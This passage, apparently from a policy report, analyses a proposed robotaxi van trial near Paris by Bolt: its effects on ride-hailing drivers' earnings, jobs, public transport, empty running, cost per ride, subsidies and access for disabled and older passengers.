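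The effect of robotaxis on drivers' earnings is difficult to measure. Waymo's reports to the Californian regulator cover its own rides, distances and collisions, but not what Uber or Lyft drivers earn on the same streets. Simply comparing earnings before and after a launch would also be misleading. If Bolt had launched a fleet in Paris at the start of 2024, robotaxis would have appeared to cause that year's fall in rides per driver, although the more likely cause was the 27% rise in the number of drivers. A fair study would compare drivers in towns with autonomous vans to drivers in similar towns without them over the same months. It would also follow the same drivers across all their platforms, because 76% of drivers work for more than one.

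The government could provide much of the information. French platforms must already give it data on individual rides in September and October, including the payment and pick-up location. The Métropole could ask for an analysis of the five municipalities and five comparable ones, starting at least a year before the first van. The partners have promised to evaluate social effects but have not specifically mentioned drivers' earnings.

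Driver turnover could soften the effect of a gradual expansion. About 13% of the drivers who were active in 2023 stopped the following year. At that rate, about 7,000 of the 54,000 drivers in Île-de-France would leave each year, more than twice the 3,200 drivers whose daily rides a fleet of 1,000 autonomous vehicles would match. The number of drivers could therefore fall without anyone being forced out, provided fewer people joined. The number of candidates for the VTC exam fell by a third in 2025, to 28,600, but the authorities still issued nearly 29,000 new VTC cards that year. Turnover would also do little for drivers who are still paying for a car and want to keep working, and a rapid expansion in one part of the region would give people no time to adjust.

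#### Bolt's two roles

Bolt would be both a platform for drivers and a buyer of rides that compete with theirs. According to the parliamentary text, the average platform commission is 20 to 25%. At that rate, if the driver receives €16, the passenger pays €20 to €21.30 and the platform keeps €4 to €5.30. With a driverless van, Bolt would keep the full fare but pay for the van, the driving system and the staff. It would have a reason to prefer the van whenever those expenses came to less than €16 for the ride.

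The incentive is stronger once the vans are on the road, because an idle van still costs money, whereas Bolt owes a VTC driver nothing for an hour without a ride, apart from any bonus it has promised. A company in that position would naturally use the vans for steady demand and keep drivers for busy periods, long trips and streets outside the vans' operating area. Drivers might then have much less work on a Tuesday afternoon, but still plenty on a Saturday night.

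While Bolt depends on drivers, it can't favour the vans too heavily when assigning rides. Even 1,000 vans could carry only about a tenth of the region's ride-hailing trips, and most drivers can work for Uber instead. If too many did, Bolt's passengers would wait longer wherever the vans could not go. Bolt could reassure drivers by publishing how it divides rides between them and the vans, and the Métropole could make publication a condition of the trial.

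#### Reactions so far

Markus Villig, Bolt's chief executive, has said that autonomous vehicles will matter only if they solve real transport problems. His statement addresses passengers' concerns more than drivers'. Tabarot's condition that automated cars complement taxis and VTC is easy to meet with 33 vans but much harder to meet with 1,000.

No French drivers' union or taxi federation appears to have taken a prominent position on the plan. Ride-hailing (VTC) drivers have had more immediate complaints, and demonstrated on 27 January 2026 over falling incomes, the growing number of drivers and tense relations with platforms, according to Lottiaux's written question to the transport minister, *Mobilisation des chauffeurs de VTC*. Several unions had already asked for a freeze on VTC exams and a halt to new entrants, according to another parliamentary question, Benbrahim's *Amélioration des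 conditions de travail des chauffeurs VTC*. These unions are unlikely to welcome autonomous vans that each do the work of three drivers.

Taxi companies may react differently from taxi drivers. G7 is preparing its own trial of automated vehicles with Clichy, so at least one large company would rather take part than leave the market to Bolt. *À Londres, des chauffeurs de taxi sont prêts à une guérilla* (Baut, 2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that some London taxi drivers have talked of staging minor collisions and blinding the cars' sensors. London's taxi trade is different from that of Paris, but the Paris partners should still treat deliberate obstruction as a safety risk, and would do well to meet drivers before choosing the five towns.

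Tessier (2026), in *Uber supprime 3 300 emplois face aux robotaxis*, reports that Uber will cut 10% of its workforce while robotaxis transform the market. The cuts are a poor guide to what might happen to drivers because the figure covers only Uber's own employees.

#### New jobs

During the trial, the vans could create almost as much work as they displaced. If each of 33 vans ran for 16 hours a day with a safety operator, the partners would need about 105 full-time operators working 35 hours a week, before allowing for holidays. Some VTC drivers would be good candidates because they know the streets and already hold a professional card. The job would also give them a regular salary until the partners stopped using safety operators.

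The permanent jobs are far fewer. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. At that rate, a fleet of 33 vans would need help about 32 times a day. One person could easily handle this, but staffing one post day and night takes about five full-time employees.

With 1,000 vans, remote staff would handle about 40 requests an hour. If each took three minutes, two assistants would be busy on average, and six on duty might be enough for busy periods, which would mean about 30 full-time jobs. Cleaning, charging and inspecting each van for 45 minutes a day would require another 150. The three minutes, the six assistants and the 45 minutes are assumptions, and the fleet would also need mechanics and recovery crews. But even if the total were several times higher, it would be well below the 3,200 drivers whose daily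 rides the vans would match.

### Whether the vans would complement public transport

The case for using autonomous vehicles to complement public transport is strongest where ordinary buses work badly. A bus line needs enough people travelling in the same direction at the same time. A transport authority may have to choose between a nearly empty bus and no service on a quiet street at eleven at night. A van that runs only when booked could take people home from the last trains and stay parked the rest of the time.

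Eurocities, a network of European cities, supports this use. Its *Making automated mobility work for European cities and people* (2026) describes an imagined commuter who takes a six-minute ride to the metro in a small shared shuttle instead of a long walk. The shuttle picks up two more groups of passengers on the way. Eurocities also mentions pilots in Tampere, Madrid, Linköping and Leuven that connected poorly served areas to main transport lines. It wants cities to set conditions on data sharing, accessibility and kerb use, and to include the vehicles in their wider transport plans.

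In the imagined trip, passengers share the vehicle, pay with a ticket and go to a station. A service that drives one person from home to work without stopping is much closer to a taxi. It could use the same van and software, but it would draw passengers away from the metro instead of bringing them to it.

Current VTC use suggests that people would not use the vans to connect with trains by default. In autumn 2024, only 13% of platform rides in France began or ended within 500 metres of a railway station, and some of those passengers were probably visiting a nearby restaurant or office rather than catching a train. The figure comes from rides that cost around €20, so a cheap van with timed connections could attract different trips. But the partners would have to design the service for this, with reserved stopping places at stations and a combined ticket.

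The evidence for late-night demand is better. Platform rides peak between 11 p.m. and midnight, and drivers spend 26% of their time with passengers between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Loupia begins with this use, imagining residents who call a van when buses are rare. But VTC drivers already serve this market, and more than one in five spend over half of their service time at night. The vans might fill a gap for people who cannot afford a VTC, but for those who can, they would mostly replace one car trip with another.

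Late buses would also be vulnerable. Suppose six people usually take the last bus from a station and three switch to the van. The bus, already hard to justify, loses half its passengers, and the authority may eventually withdraw it. The other three would then depend on a private service whose price can rise. This could happen on one line even if the 33 vans had no visible effect on the region's 11.4 million daily trips.

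Ride counts alone cannot show which trips the vans replace, because Bolt's data does not record whether a new passenger used to drive, take the bus or stay at home. Bolt could use its app to ask a random sample of passengers, immediately after the ride, what they would have done without the van. People do not always answer accurately, so the evaluators should also compare passenger numbers on nearby bus lines with those on similar lines elsewhere. Île-de-France Mobilités has the ticket data for this, which is another reason to involve it early.

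### Empty running and traffic

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their distance without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard calculates this from data Waymo must give the state regulator. Total distance rose by 18%, rides fell by 3%, and distance driven with no ride assigned rose by half.

The share of driving done with passengers had earlier risen from 45% to around 58% as the service matured, so the increase in empty running may not last. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained passengers, prepared to open new areas, or distributed its cars poorly after resuming freeway trips. The data can't separate these causes. A new service near Paris would probably have at least two of the same problems, because Bolt would still be learning where passengers wait and would want spare vans to keep waiting times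 short.

Waymo's average ride was about 6.8 kilometres, but its cars drove 13.1 kilometres for each ride. Whether such a service adds traffic depends on how its passengers used to travel:

- Someone who would have walked or taken a bus adds 13.1 kilometres of driving.
- Someone who would have driven alone replaces 6.8 kilometres with 13.1, and so adds 6.3.
- Three neighbours who share a van instead of each driving alone replace about 20 kilometres with 13, plus any detours.

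If passengers switch from VTCs (ride-hailing cars), the effect on traffic depends on how far VTC drivers travel between rides, which the French figures do not include. Drivers spend an average of 6.4 minutes reaching each passenger, nearly a quarter of their service time, and may drive further after the ride to find the next one.

The vans would therefore reduce traffic mainly through shared rides. Île-de-France Mobilités gives an average of 0.73 passengers per Californian robotaxi, which corresponds to 1.4 people per occupied car if passengers are aboard for 52% of the distance. Making the same trips in an eight-seat van would use more road space and electricity for no benefit.

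With 800 rides a day at 13.1 kilometres each, the trial fleet would drive about 10,000 kilometres daily, roughly twice the distance assumed above in the estimate of injury crashes during a pilot. Paris trips may well be shorter, but even a short ride can involve a lot of driving without passengers. The partners could limit this empty driving by parking vans near stations between trains and reporting the share of kilometres driven empty every month. A city could also charge the operator for empty kilometres, though it would have to avoid penalising trips to pick up remote passengers who have no other transport.

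Electric vans would reduce exhaust emissions when they replaced VTC rides, since only 13% of VTC vehicles were electric or hydrogen-powered in 2024. VTC cars emitted an average of 119 grams of greenhouse gases per kilometre. This benefit is shrinking because electric and hydrogen models made up 42% of new VTC vehicles in 2024. Vans that drew passengers from the metro would not reduce exhaust emissions, since the metro already runs on electricity.

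### The cost of a ride

A driverless van costs a lot per day but little per extra ride, while a VTC driver costs Bolt money mainly when carrying a passenger. The following calculation uses round figures because no partner has published a price for the van or the driving system.

| Cost per van per day | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Van and driving system | €120,000 over five years | €66 |
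| Insurance, repairs and depot | Round figure | €45 |
| Cleaning and charging | 45 minutes at €25 an hour | €19 |
| Remote assistance and recovery | Two posts, day and night, for 33 vans | €36 |
| Total | | €166 |

Electricity adds about €1 per ride, and a safety operator working 16 hours a day adds €400 daily. The next table compares the resulting cost per ride with the €16 that a VTC driver receives for an average ride in Paris and its inner suburbs.

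| Rides per van per day | Nobody aboard | With a safety operator | VTC driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | €8 | €25 | €16 |
| 12 | €15 | €48 | €16 |
| 6 | €29 | €95 | €16 |

Under these assumptions, a driverless van costs less than a VTC driver if it makes at least 12 rides a day. With a safety operator aboard, it costs more, even at Waymo's record pace. The trial will therefore almost certainly lose money, and its cost per ride will be a poor guide to that of a later service unless the partners separate the operator's wages from other costs.

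The calculation leaves out the software developer's fee, the engineering and the safety files. If these cost €2 million a year for 33 vans, they would add about €7 per ride at 24 rides per van per day, and nearly all the saving over a VTC driver would disappear. A larger fleet would spread these costs over more rides. The cost of remote assistance would also fall, from about 75 cents per ride with 33 vans to 15 cents with 1,000, if six assistants were enough for the larger fleet.

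#### Who would pay for quiet hours

These figures are a problem for the partners' stated aims. There are few rides on quiet evenings and in poorly served streets, and at six rides a day the driverless van costs nearly twice as much per ride as the VTC driver. When demand is low, a driver can go home or work in central Paris at no cost to the platform, but the operator still has to recover the cost of the van.

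An operator could more easily afford to run vans late at night if daytime fares already covered their purchase price. An extra ride at 11 p.m. would then cost little more than the electricity, some wear and a share of the night staffing. But many daytime passengers would come from ride-hailing (VTC) and public transport, so the service best able to pay for filling late-night gaps might also compete most with existing transport.

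The alternative is a public subsidy. If passengers paid €2, about the price of a bus ticket, and each van made six rides a day, the subsidy would be about €27 per ride, or €1.9 million a year for 33 vans. At 24 rides a day, it would fall to €6 per ride, but the annual total would still be around €1.7 million because there would be four times as many rides. Whoever paid would want to compare this with the cost of serving the same people by minibus or with vouchers for VTC rides.

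Other ADACities applicants face the same funding problem after their pilots end. In Paris, Bolt could agree to provide a minimum evening service in exchange for permission to run profitable daytime rides. Île-de-France Mobilités could also buy a fixed number of service hours, as it does with buses. Either arrangement would be clearer than relying on Bolt to serve quiet streets voluntarily.

### Disabled and older passengers

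The vans could improve access for wheelchair users, since only 0.4% of VTC vehicles in France are adapted to carry someone in a wheelchair, compared with 4.1% of Paris taxis. If that national rate applied in Île-de-France, its 54,000 VTC drivers would have just over 200 adapted vehicles. If five of the 33 vans in the trial were adapted, they would make up 15% of the fleet. A van also has more headroom than an ordinary car and enough floor space for a ramp.

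Passengers in wheelchairs normally need someone to deploy the ramp, position the wheelchair and fasten its straps. An automatic ramp can deploy itself, but many passengers find it difficult to secure a wheelchair without help. Bolt and Stellantis could send an attendant on request or keep one aboard some vans. They would have to include the attendant's wage in the cost, and avoid making disabled passengers wait much longer than everyone else.

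Older passengers may need to book by telephone, or need help at the kerb or with their shopping. A pick-up point 200 metres away can make the service useless for someone who needs to rest after 100 metres. In Eurocities' imagined example, the commuter's father walks slowly and has to stop often. A shuttle that came close to his door would help him more than a faster one that stopped at the end of the street. The software therefore needs to recognise safe stopping places near homes, and the municipalities may have to reserve some.

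A trial with safety operators could make the service seem more accessible than it would be without them, because an operator may help a passenger with a walking frame even if that is not part of the job. The evaluators should record every time an operator helps someone in or out. They should also run some trips in which the operator stays seated and disabled volunteers use the van on their own, with an attendant nearby in case they need help.
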